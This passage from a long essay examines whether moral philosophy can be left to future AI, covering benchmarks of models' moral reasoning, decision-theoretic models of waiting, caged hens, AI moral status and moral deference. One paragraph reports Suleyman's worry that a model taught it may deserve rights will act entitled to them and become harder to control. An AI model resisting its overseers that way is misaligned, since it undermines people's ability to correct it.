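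He points out that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they leave the observable universe. Evolution produced general intelligence, and philosophical ability came with it without being selected for. Developers could aim for that ability directly, and they would have enormous amounts of AI labour to look for better methods. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so he expects it to move faster than empirical science once AI can do it well.

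One reader of the essay on Forethought's site disputed this last point. We are confident about those distant stars because our physics rests on a great deal of observation, and the reader thought moral progress also came from experience of the world. If so, faster thinking would speed up only part of moral progress.

Bentham's Bulldog describes four ways in which AI might become good at philosophy.

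The most modest possibility is that today's models simply improve. He rates their philosophical answers as better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students. Later versions might become sharper than the best human philosophers and still not settle the questions on which those philosophers disagree. He thinks the world would then still have sensible decision-makers, but would probably lose most of the value of the best future.

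Skill at philosophy might also come automatically with superintelligence, as it came with human intelligence. He considers this uncertain, because careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent. An AI that started from bad moral assumptions could end up with a theory that is coherent but still bad.

In his third route, philosophers grade AI on the quality of its reasoning, whether or not they agree with it, until the AI is somewhat better than they are. That AI then grades the next generation, and each later generation grades its successor. This works only if people and AI can recognise philosophy better than their own, as someone can admire a great philosopher without being able to match one. A reader replied that this was "not at all obvious". The risk of failure would also compound. If each generation had a 90% chance of grading the next one well, and later generations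 never corrected a failure, ten steps would succeed only 35% of the time. Bentham's Bulldog raises another worry, that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

The last route, which he considers arguably the most promising, comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple theories. Developers would then test them on questions in science, mathematics and forecasting whose answers can be checked, and trust the most accurate ones on questions whose answers can't.

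But the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics. A reader commenting on the essay suggested also asking whether each AI's methods seem reasonable in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should add philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. Such cases would catch an AI that defends pointless torture, but people most want to leave to AI the cases where they aren't confident.

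An AI that can't feel pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. Delaney replies that models pick up human intuitions from training data, and that people could build conscious AI to study ethics if consciousness proved necessary. To build it responsibly, they would first need to answer some of the AI welfare questions he wants to defer.

The 60% is a probability that something is possible at all. It doesn't include a date or an estimate of how much faster the work would go, so it can't replace g in the wait calculation.

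### Why philosophical skill might lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for years that AI may become powerful before it becomes wise. He describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Philosophy is extremely slow, but it may work on any kind of problem. Once philosophers find a reliable method for some class of questions, as they did for much of science, other people can use it to answer those questions without philosophy.

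Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas and arguments
- judging the ones that already exist
- changing how one does both, in light of the arguments one has met

Dai thinks AI might learn to judge arguments fairly easily. There is little training data for the first activity, though, and the third happens in people's heads, where developers can't record it. An AI trained only to judge could search for the arguments that score best, but Dai sees no way to be confident that this would reach the conclusions human reflection would. The ladder depends heavily on judging arguments, so it is exposed to this problem.

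*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, presents the opposite view. Williamson, a longtime Oxford philosopher, thinks philosophy is a science much like the others and advances through small contributions from thousands of people. The post infers that AI that can automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. Its author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter asked why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, people have formal theories of mathematical proof and scientific inference but nothing similar for philosophy.

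Dai has conceded in online discussions that his specific arguments are not very strong. He relies mainly on the view that people should worry about the problem until they have good reason not to. In 2026 he was still discussing whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science, in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*

A lag would do more than postpone the answers. Dai also worries that AI will create new philosophical problems faster than it solves old ones. In the model, this means that the amount of work grows while people wait. If it grows at a continuous rate m, a job that starts after a delay s will take

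N·e^(−(g − m)s)

and the break-even length becomes 1/(g − m). If AI's speed at philosophy doubles every five years and the amount of work doubles every ten, the break-even length rises from 7.2 years to 14.4. If m is as large as g, waiting never brings the finish forward.

### What experiments have measured

The dataset from Cooper and colleagues tests the second of Dai's three activities. It contains 951 critiques of short arguments on topics such as ethics, consciousness and voting. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and five other people each rated fewer.

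One argument is meant to derive an "ought" from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Three human raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

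Cooper and colleagues then measured how often models ranked a worse critique above a better one, counting large mistakes more heavily. The table shows the results for successive OpenAI models.

| Model | Version date | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | | 0.173 |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
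| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

The error fell by almost half in 19 months, and several newer generations of models have appeared since. But we can't calculate g from these figures either, because a model that ranks objections more accurately doesn't necessarily settle a moral question any sooner.

The experiment also gives some support to Dai's worry. Letting the same model reason at length before answering made little difference. Error fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.1, from 0.090 to 0.086, and rose for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over. The evidence is mixed, though, because OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a much lower error than GPT-4.1 (0.127), a model from the same month without that training.

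A model could also do well by recognising writing style rather than judging the critiques' quality, because the long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by AI were more often weak. And the scores in the table measure agreement with one person.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whole moral analyses written by AI models. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show affection, and the user asks whether to force it down. The criteria cover things such as noticing what is at stake, weighing it, and giving useful advice. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they did on *MoReBench*.

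To check that their criteria were fair, the researchers asked experts to write good analyses that reached opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets of analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. The test therefore doesn't favour either side, but this also means that a high score isn't evidence that the conclusion is right.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* underestimates the models. When they asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, the models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, while their ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

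After the rewrite, though, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Either nearly every model can now do this kind of analysis, or the revised test is too easy to tell them apart. Either way, the test can't measure how quickly AI is improving at ethics. Bunched scores might also help explain why skill in mathematics didn't predict results on the original test. AI models proposed and reviewed the rewrites and graded the answers, so they may have favoured wording that suits AI. Zhu and Lazar add that without a human score on the same task, nobody can tell whether the original results were better or worse than a person's.

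Law, like moral philosophy, is a field in which good answers can differ. *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors compared answers to questions about contracts without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's answers above their colleagues'. However, these were short answers for students, and writing them is much easier than resolving a dispute that has divided experts for centuries.

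The *AI Philosophy Competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, is testing whether AI can produce original philosophical work. It invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how it was produced. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them. Submissions closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January. A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can write philosophy that experts admire, but the judges have no known correct answer against which to check its conclusion.

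### The part of ethics that people can prove

Some moral philosophy does have checkable results. An impossibility theorem shows that several attractive claims can't all be true. Population ethics has many of these, and a simple one uses four claims:

1. If everyone in a population becomes better off, and extra people with lives worth living are added, the result is better.
2. Of two populations of the same size, one with more total welfare, shared equally, is better than one with less, shared unequally.
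3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
4. A thousand people with excellent lives are better than any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose an excellent life has a welfare of 100 and a life worth nothing to the person has 0. Population A contains 1,000 people at 100. Population B contains the same people at 101 and a million others at 1, so B is better than A by the first claim. Population C has as many people as B, all at 2. Its total welfare is about 2 million, compared with 1.1 million in B, so C is better than B by the second claim. The third claim then implies that C is better than A. But everyone in C has a life barely worth living, so the fourth claim implies that A is better than C. We therefore have to reject at least one of the four claims.

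A computer can check this argument, and AI could search for others like it. But the theorem doesn't show which claim to give up, and philosophers still argue about that. The hard part of finding a new theorem is usually choosing claims whose conflict would be informative. In an informal trial, a writer asked Claude for three new impossibility proofs and found two uninteresting. The third extended a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but the writer thought the result fairly obvious.

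Users disagree about how much AI helps. According to a summary of a podcast by Wiblin, MacAskill finds ChatGPT "absurdly useful" for analytic philosophy. A reader of the informal trial found language models surprisingly bad at it, even at inventing proofs. He suggested this was because the text they learn from contains very little bad mathematics but a lot of bad philosophy.

The same reader guessed that about 10% of papers in analytic philosophy include a proof of some kind. If proofs were also 10% of the work and AI did them instantly, the whole job would be only 1.1 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The break-even length for waiting would be ten times that of a job consisting entirely of proofs. A good theorem can save more time than this by showing that a theory philosophers are looking for can't exist.

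### What "better" would mean

If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, an AI is better at ethics the more of them it finds. Inquirers who make no mistakes should then reach the same conclusions, however different their starting views. Moral questions then have definite answers, although it may be that nobody can recognise them.

If moral truth depends instead on what people would value after ideal reflection, Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI's task would be easier, because the question of what people would conclude under given conditions has a checkable answer. But nobody can put people through centuries of ideal reflection to check a prediction. People would also have to agree on what counts as ideal, and different choices might lead to different values.

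In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, takes seriously the possibility that moral questions have no single correct answer. He uses the example of medical experiments on pigs. People might extend their existing moral ideas to this case in several ways, none of them objectively correct, and still care a great deal that AI does it in a way they would endorse. Teaching ethics to AI would then be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of this kind of philosophy eventually, but his main worry is that it might not be disposed to do it.

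On this view, a faster AI helps only if it reasons in the way people want. If it used a method they would reject, it would only reach the wrong conclusions sooner. People also differ in how they would reflect, so each person or group may have a different task, with its own N. Before the AI could start, they would have to choose whose way of reflecting it should follow. If no method is objectively correct, they couldn't leave that choice to a neutral expert.

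People's current ethics may also shape the AI that is supposed to improve on them. The astronomers of 1999 didn't have this problem, because their simulations had no effect on the next generation of chips, but AI developers decide which moral answers to reward. A Forethought podcast discusses how rejecting answers that seem weird to people could lock in mediocre values. A correct answer might well seem weird, as the abolition of slavery once did to many slaveholders. Cooper and colleagues likewise worried that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, though their rankings didn't show this. *MoReBench* found that models favoured some moral theories, including a form of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, perhaps as a side effect of training. How fast AI improves at ethics therefore depends partly on moral philosophy already done, so philosophers who stop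 work to wait for better AI may slow its improvement or send it in the wrong direction.

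## Moral decisions that cannot wait for the answer

Even if their work didn't help train AI, philosophers would have a reason to keep going, because a partial answer to a moral question can already improve people's choices, whereas a half-finished simulation is useless to an astronomer. Someone who knows that pigs feel pain has a reason to avoid causing it, even without knowing how much that pain matters compared with a person's. If everyone stops working on a moral question until AI can answer it, people who have to act in the meantime must rely on what they believe now.

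### Evan Williams on unknown wrongs

The harm from relying on current moral beliefs depends on how wrong they are. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. To count as a moral catastrophe, the wrong must be serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), have a great many victims, and involve much of society. He assumes that there are moral facts and that an honest mistake doesn't make an act right, so anyone who rejects either assumption can reject the argument.

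Williams first supports this claim with the moral blind spots of past societies, which Bentham's Bulldog also cites against locking in today's values. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they still owned slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but couldn't see how much remained. Williams also expects the first generation with fully correct values to have parents whose values were nearly correct, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

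History shows that moral blind spots are common, but not that ours are as bad as slavery. A society that has corrected its worst errors may have only smaller ones left.

His other argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose people are 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not a catastrophe, and that the 15 questions are independent. The chance that they are right about all of them is

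0.95¹⁵ = 0.46

so there is a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. Each error on the list would harm about a million people a year or be comparably bad. For example, the United States slaughters about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people.

Williams chose the 15 and the 95% only as an illustration, and the questions aren't really independent. Someone who is wrong about pigs is probably wrong about cows too. If all 15 errors stood or fell together, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5%, and if no two could both be real, it would be 75%. But the expected harm is the same in every case:

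15 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 750,000 victims a year

On these figures, even a short delay allows a lot of harm. In the earlier example of a 300-year question, 12 years of human philosophy brought AI's answer forward by about two weeks. Two weeks of harm at this rate means almost 30,000 victims.

The victims benefit only if people act on the answer. Williams imagines that a philosopher knows conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows dolphins are conscious, and an engineer can design a safer fishing net. No dolphin benefits until the three combine what they know and persuade the fishermen or a legislature. He would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war, including less privacy and more austere lives, to speed up this process if there were reason to think they would work. He admits that such measures might be wrongs that later generations have to undo.

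### What moral information is worth

A large possible wrong doesn't show that a particular inquiry is worth its cost. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, adapt a standard method from decision theory to this problem:

value of moral information = expected value of the choice after inquiry − expected value of the choice now

The main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. It can pay for malaria prevention, which provides one extra year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or it can campaign for cage-free eggs, where every $100 keeps 3,800 hens out of cages for a year. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that the campaign has no value, and gives a 1% chance that a year out of a cage for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Its expected value is therefore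 38,000 years, which is less than 100,000, so she chooses malaria prevention.

Suppose she could find out for certain which view is right. There is a 99% chance that she would still choose malaria prevention and gain nothing, and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years on average, and because she can buy a year for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

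Philosophical research never provides certainty, and its value drops quickly as it becomes less reliable.

| Chance that the research points to the right view | Most the foundation should pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | nothing |

If the research were 70% reliable, a result in favour of the hens would raise her confidence in their importance from 1% to only 2.3%. The campaign would then be worth about 87,000 years, still less than malaria prevention. The research would be worthless for this decision because she would make the same choice whatever the result. It could change her choice only if its reliability were above about 73%.

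The prospect of better advice can be a reason to wait. If philosophers today are 75% reliable and a future AI will be 90% reliable, the AI's advice on one grant is worth nearly eight times as much as theirs. But a foundation that makes such a grant every year can't take back the ones it has already made. If it will make four before the AI arrives, research that informs all four is worth up to $1.2 million now.

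Inquiry also takes time that people could spend acting. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of a student who is unsure how much more her family matters than strangers. On its figures, she should be willing to spend up to 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics if she would then know the answer for certain. Harris (2021) argues in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* that every decision is forced, in the sense that a person must either decide now or continue to deliberate. Continuing to deliberate can therefore be the wrong choice.

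### When AI might not find the answer

Whether to begin an inquiry now also depends on the chance that AI will finish it. Suppose a moral question would take people 10 years to answer. In year 4 an AI arrives that has a 60% chance of being able to answer it in six months, and otherwise will never answer it. Assume people learn immediately whether it can.

| Plan | Answer if AI succeeds | Answer if AI fails | Average |
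|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | year 4.5 | year 10 | year 6.7 |
| Wait for AI | year 4.5 | year 14 | year 8.3 |

Starting now brings the answer forward by 1.6 years on average. But there is a 60% chance that AI will make four years of human work redundant, so the average loss is 2.4 years of work. Starting now is therefore worthwhile if getting the answer a year sooner is worth more than 1.5 years of work.

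When AI arrives doesn't affect this ratio, as long as it arrives before people would have finished. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, the ratio is p/(1 − p). If p is 50%, getting the answer a year earlier has to be worth one year of work, and if p is 90%, it has to be worth nine.

So far the example has treated the inquiry like a simulation, with no value until it is complete. Suppose instead that the full answer is worth 1 unit for every year people have it, and that doing a tenth of the work gives them a tenth of that benefit. If AI succeeds, people who started early will have gained 1 unit from partial answers by the time it finishes. If AI fails, they will be 4 units ahead of those who waited. The average gain from starting now is

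0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 units

Suppose people must also make a related decision in year 3. Neither people nor AI can finish by then, so only partial answers can help. If three years of work raise the chance of a good decision from 50% to 60%, and a good decision is worth 20 units more than a bad one, starting early gains another 2 units.

| What the calculation includes | Gain from starting now | Start now if a year of work costs less than |
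|---|---|---|
| Only the finished answer | 1.6 units | 0.67 units |
| Partial answers as well | 2.2 units | 0.92 units |
| A decision in year 3 as well | 4.2 units | 1.75 units |

Partial answers can also mislead. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that people probably often change their minds too much when they meet a new moral argument. If three years of work lowered the chance of a good decision to 45%, the total gain would fall to 1.2 units, less than in the simplest version.

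### Farmed animals

European lawmakers are about to decide how long farmers can keep hens in cages. After nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition called End the Cage Age, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that date, and in November 2026 an EU court ruled that it had failed in its duty to publish a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). The court did not order a ban. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the Commission owes the public a timetable only while it still intends to act.

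FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft law that the Commission was expected to present on 9 December. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing farms would have 12 years, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. About 135 million hens in the EU, just over a third of the flock, lived in cages in 2025. If that number fell steadily to zero over the 12 years, hens would still spend a total of about 810 million years in cages.

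Under the rule for postponing a project, the moral question can't wait, because lawmakers need an answer before AI is likely to provide one. They can decide without a complete theory of animal ethics. The draft estimates that its reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of an egg, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks. The other 0.2 cents come to about 60 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that caging hens is seriously wrong should still support the change if sparing a hen a year in a cage would be worth at least €6, assuming caging is seriously wrong.

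More research would help people close to that threshold, but it wouldn't change anyone else's choice. A lack of moral theory also doesn't explain the three years since the missed deadline, because the Commission had already promised to act. An AI that settled the question in 2030 would help caged hens sooner if the law let governments shorten the transition at a set review date.

### The moral status of AI systems

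With every model they release, AI developers have to make decisions about the moral status of AI, including what to teach the model about its own nature and how users may treat it. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that, given the evidence, people can no longer dismiss the possibility that leading AI systems are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, flatly denies it in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026).

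Anthropic has taken a precaution without settling the question. Since 12 November 2026, its usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. One Claude model gave a 15% to 20% chance that it was conscious, and the researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15% in 2025. The model's figure is weak evidence, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain.

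The ban would barely affect most users, so even someone who thinks consciousness very unlikely could support it. Suleyman objects to teaching a model that it might deserve rights, because he fears it will act as though it is entitled to them and become much harder to control. He also argues that society needs norms for this training now, because it can't add them once such systems are everywhere. He and advocates of AI welfare recommend different precautions, but neither side thinks developers can wait for a theory of consciousness.

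Legal personhood for AI systems is a much larger decision. If they are conscious, denying them protection might harm enormous numbers of them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that giving them personhood would be unjustified and disastrous. The paper doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, but it considers current systems unlikely to have it, or to have the kind that personhood requires. Because a mistake in either direction could be disastrous, better information is worth far more here than for a rule against pointless cruelty.

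Partial answers could help well before anyone explains consciousness. For example, if researchers could tell whether a model's reports about itself reflect anything more than its training, developers would know how much weight to give those reports. Some of this research may be easier with later AI, but developers will have released several more models by then.

### Infinite ethics

Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many lives. If the universe goes on forever, with life throughout, adding up everyone's welfare no longer works. If everyone in one world has a welfare of 1, and the same people have a welfare of 2 in another, the second world seems clearly better. But both totals are infinite, so comparing totals can't rank it higher.

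One solution is to compare the worlds person by person, but this fails if they contain different people. Another is to count people in a fixed order, but the result can depend on the order. In a world with infinitely many lives at +1 and infinitely many at −1, the running total rises forever if we count two good lives for every bad one, and falls forever if we count two bad lives for every good one. Both orders eventually include everyone, so neither is obviously right.

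No government or company has a deadline for solving this problem. When two policies differ only in their effects on a finite number of people, we can usually compare those effects and ignore the rest of the universe, which is the same either way.

The main reason for urgency is that any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, has infinite expected value, so it could outweigh every ordinary consideration. Harris calls a theory fanatical when it determines a decision in this way, no matter how implausible it is. If this reasoning is correct, infinite ethics affects every choice people make today. But nobody knows which everyday choices make an infinite benefit more likely, apart from helping civilisation survive long enough to find out, and people already have good reasons to do that.

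A few more years of human work on infinite ethics would therefore probably change very few decisions. Much of the subject also consists of mathematical proofs, which AI can already produce and computers can check. If AI has a 90% chance of success, starting early is worthwhile only if having the answer a year sooner is worth nine years of work. It therefore makes much more sense to defer work on infinite ethics than work on the treatment of hens or AI systems, although, as in population ethics, a proof may not show which principle to reject.

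### Caution instead of research

People who have to act before they have an answer might do more good by being careful than by doing more philosophy. They can hedge by choosing an option that is acceptable under several moral views. For example, a person who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them. People can also delay choices that they couldn't reverse.

Hedging works well for caged hens because the precaution is cheap and acceptable on most moral views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord likewise think that, on almost any reasonable view, uncertainty gives people good reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken. But they show that the general case for vegetarianism is less simple. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and on some views it is good to create animals with happy lives. Any extra money spent on a vegetarian diet might also do more good elsewhere. If the diet costs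 an extra $1.53 a week, the total over 40 years is enough to save a person's life, according to the 2016 estimate they use.

The result of hedging can even depend on how people compare moral theories. Suppose someone thinks human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but suspects that they might matter equally. Equality could mean that animals matter 10,000 times more than she thought, or that people matter 10,000 times less. Eating chicken is a grave moral risk on the first interpretation, but not on the second. She has to do some moral philosophy to judge which is more plausible before she can hedge sensibly.

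Williams adds that many issues have no safe option. A country can fight too many foreign wars, or too few if it has a duty to rescue people from tyrants. Money that a society spends guarding against one possible wrong cannot also guard against another, and a society cannot hedge against an error nobody has thought of.

In the foundation example, if the leader hedged by giving $1 million of her $10 million to the hens, she would lose 10,000 expected years of human life and gain the equivalent of 3,800. Research that is 90% reliable would instead gain about 23,000 years, before subtracting the cost of the research. But research that is only 70% reliable would gain nothing, while hedging would at least ensure that she does some good if the hens matter. Her choice between hedging and research should depend on how reliable she thinks moral inquiry is and how much she wants to avoid the worst outcome.

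Delaying irreversible choices avoids some of these problems because it protects people even from errors they haven't identified. Williams describes the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. He thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have been wrong. He recommends laws that expire unless people renew them, and savings that would help a society pay for sudden moral reforms. But expiry dates also make good laws easier to lose.

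This kind of caution suits choices such as AI personhood or the settlement of other star systems, as long as postponing them keeps the options open. It does much less for the victims of ongoing harm. For example, a hen caged throughout 2027 would not benefit if the EU changed the law in 2032.

Caution also leaves the underlying error in place until somebody finds it. Williams therefore wants society both to become more flexible and to speed up moral inquiry. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on working out what people ought to do. Society could therefore pay for much more of this research without giving up many precautions, although the small budget doesn't prove that more research would help.

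## Whether people can take over a moral conclusion from AI

More moral research helps only if people can use its findings. An astronomer can use a simulation's output without following the calculation, and the 1999 model assumes that the output is the same whoever or whatever produces it. Many philosophers doubt that this holds for ethics. They debate moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim on the word of a trusted source without understanding the reasons for it.

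*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Hills 2009) gives a much-discussed example. Eleanor likes meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows is reliable, and believes her when she says it is wrong. Many people find this odd, though they would not find it odd if Eleanor asked whether pigs can feel pain. An experiment in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?* (Andow 2020) confirmed that people treat moral and factual claims differently in this way.

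Suppose Eleanor asks a moral question of an AI that is better at ethics than any person. If she can simply adopt its answer, people can leave moral research to AI the way they leave arithmetic to computers.

### The case against deferring

Hills accepts that Eleanor may learn something true from her adviser, but says Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) defines as a set of six abilities. If eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer, Eleanor should be able to follow that explanation and give it in her own words. She should also be able to get from the reason to the conclusion, and from the conclusion back to the reason. The last two abilities are making those same two inferences in similar cases, such as eggs, or meat grown from cells without harming an animal. Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practising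 and can rarely pick up from being told.

Understanding helps Eleanor judge new cases correctly. Hills also thinks it affects the moral worth of what she does. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Eleanor is in the same position if she gives up meat because of the AI's verdict rather than because of what happens to the pigs.

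In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk given in August, McGrath (2026) defended a similar explanation and applied it to artificial moral advisers. She was replying partly to Williamson, who argued in 2025 that unease about moral deference merely reflects a culture that prizes autonomy. In earlier work, McGrath had pointed out that this unease is a puzzle for anyone who believes in objective moral facts, because people readily defer to scientists and geographers about other facts that are hard to discover. Part of her answer was that people can check a moral expert's verdicts only by using their own moral judgment.

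Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He thinks relying on it would still be worse than relying on the map, for reasons to do with the person's character. Someone who learns from the app that eating meat is wrong might feel nothing about it, or fail to connect it with anything else they believe. But he grants that if finding out for themselves would be very burdensome, they should probably almost always defer.

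Howell also distinguishes several kinds of deference, which matter a good deal for an AI adviser.

| What Eleanor asks | What she takes on trust | Howell's view |
|---|---|---|
| Can pigs suffer, and would farmers raise fewer if I stopped buying pork? | facts | generally fine |
| I care about animals and about my family's traditions. Which matters more here? | how to weigh values she already has | somewhat troubling |
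| Do animals matter morally at all? | a new value | most troubling |

Much of what AI could contribute to ethics belongs in the first row, where almost nobody objects. For the other two rows, Hills's view implies that an AI that only gives verdicts leaves out something valuable, even if its verdicts are accurate. An AI that explained its reasons and tried them out with Eleanor on new cases would do better, but she would still have to learn at her own speed.

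### The case for deferring

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose Eleanor would reach the right answer 60% of the time on her own and the AI would reach it 90% of the time. By insisting on her own judgment, she raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to 40%, and if the mistake is to go on eating meat, animals suffer. Deferring can then be her duty, and even admirable. Enoch thinks deferring seems odd because moral emotions are usually about particular things, such as an animal's pain, while someone who defers cares about doing whatever turns out to be right.

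*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) points out that people take moral advice all the time and have good reasons to. Eleanor enjoys meat, so she has an interest in deciding that eating it is harmless, and more reflection may only give her time to find an excuse. Other people may also have had more practice at making a particular moral distinction. McGrath's worry about checking applies to Eleanor's own moral judgment too, since she can't check that independently either. Sliwa adds that Eleanor deserves blame if she believes the adviser is more reliable than she is but ignores its advice so that her action will have more moral worth.

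Yet Sliwa agrees that Eleanor shouldn't simply believe her friend. Thoughtful people disagree about meat, and another friend, equally reliable in general, might have said the opposite. Similarly, she shouldn't simply believe an expert who attributes a painting to Monet when other experts call it a fake. So Sliwa's defence gives only limited support to leaving ethics to AI, because the questions people most want to leave to it are controversial. Eleanor would need some reason to think the AI is reliable about this question in particular. It could help if the AI had done well on related questions she could judge.

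Eleanor has reason to be cautious about moral conclusions from current models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models by rewriting moral conflicts while keeping the underlying problem the same. Superficial changes made relatively little difference to the verdicts, but changes in point of view had a large effect. Eleanor could get a different answer by telling the story from another point of view, so she can at least ask twice, once from each. A future AI may be more consistent.

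The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills thinks that some people should do as a better judge tells them, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to drink like a moderate person. A philosophy blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that understanding is valuable but doubts that this makes it bad to accept testimony. Eleanor could stop eating meat today because the AI advises it, and keep asking why until she understands. Howell separates deferring in action from deferring in belief, and Eleanor would only have to defer in action. The pigs would benefit immediately, and she would lose nothing she would have gained by ignoring the advice.

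### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Eleanor's plan works only if she keeps asking. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people respond to an AI's reasons or just to its recommendation. In one dilemma, somebody has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, and then a stranger offers $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

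In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others from a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to their answers. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four earlier studies in which more than 2,600 participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. The first experiment helps explain the apparent conflict between these results, since people can say they distrust an adviser and still follow its advice.

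In the second experiment, 490 people first asked the AI for help with everyday problems. The researchers had instructed the AI to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. The people who got useless advice thought much less of the AI, but there was no evidence that its later moral advice influenced them less.

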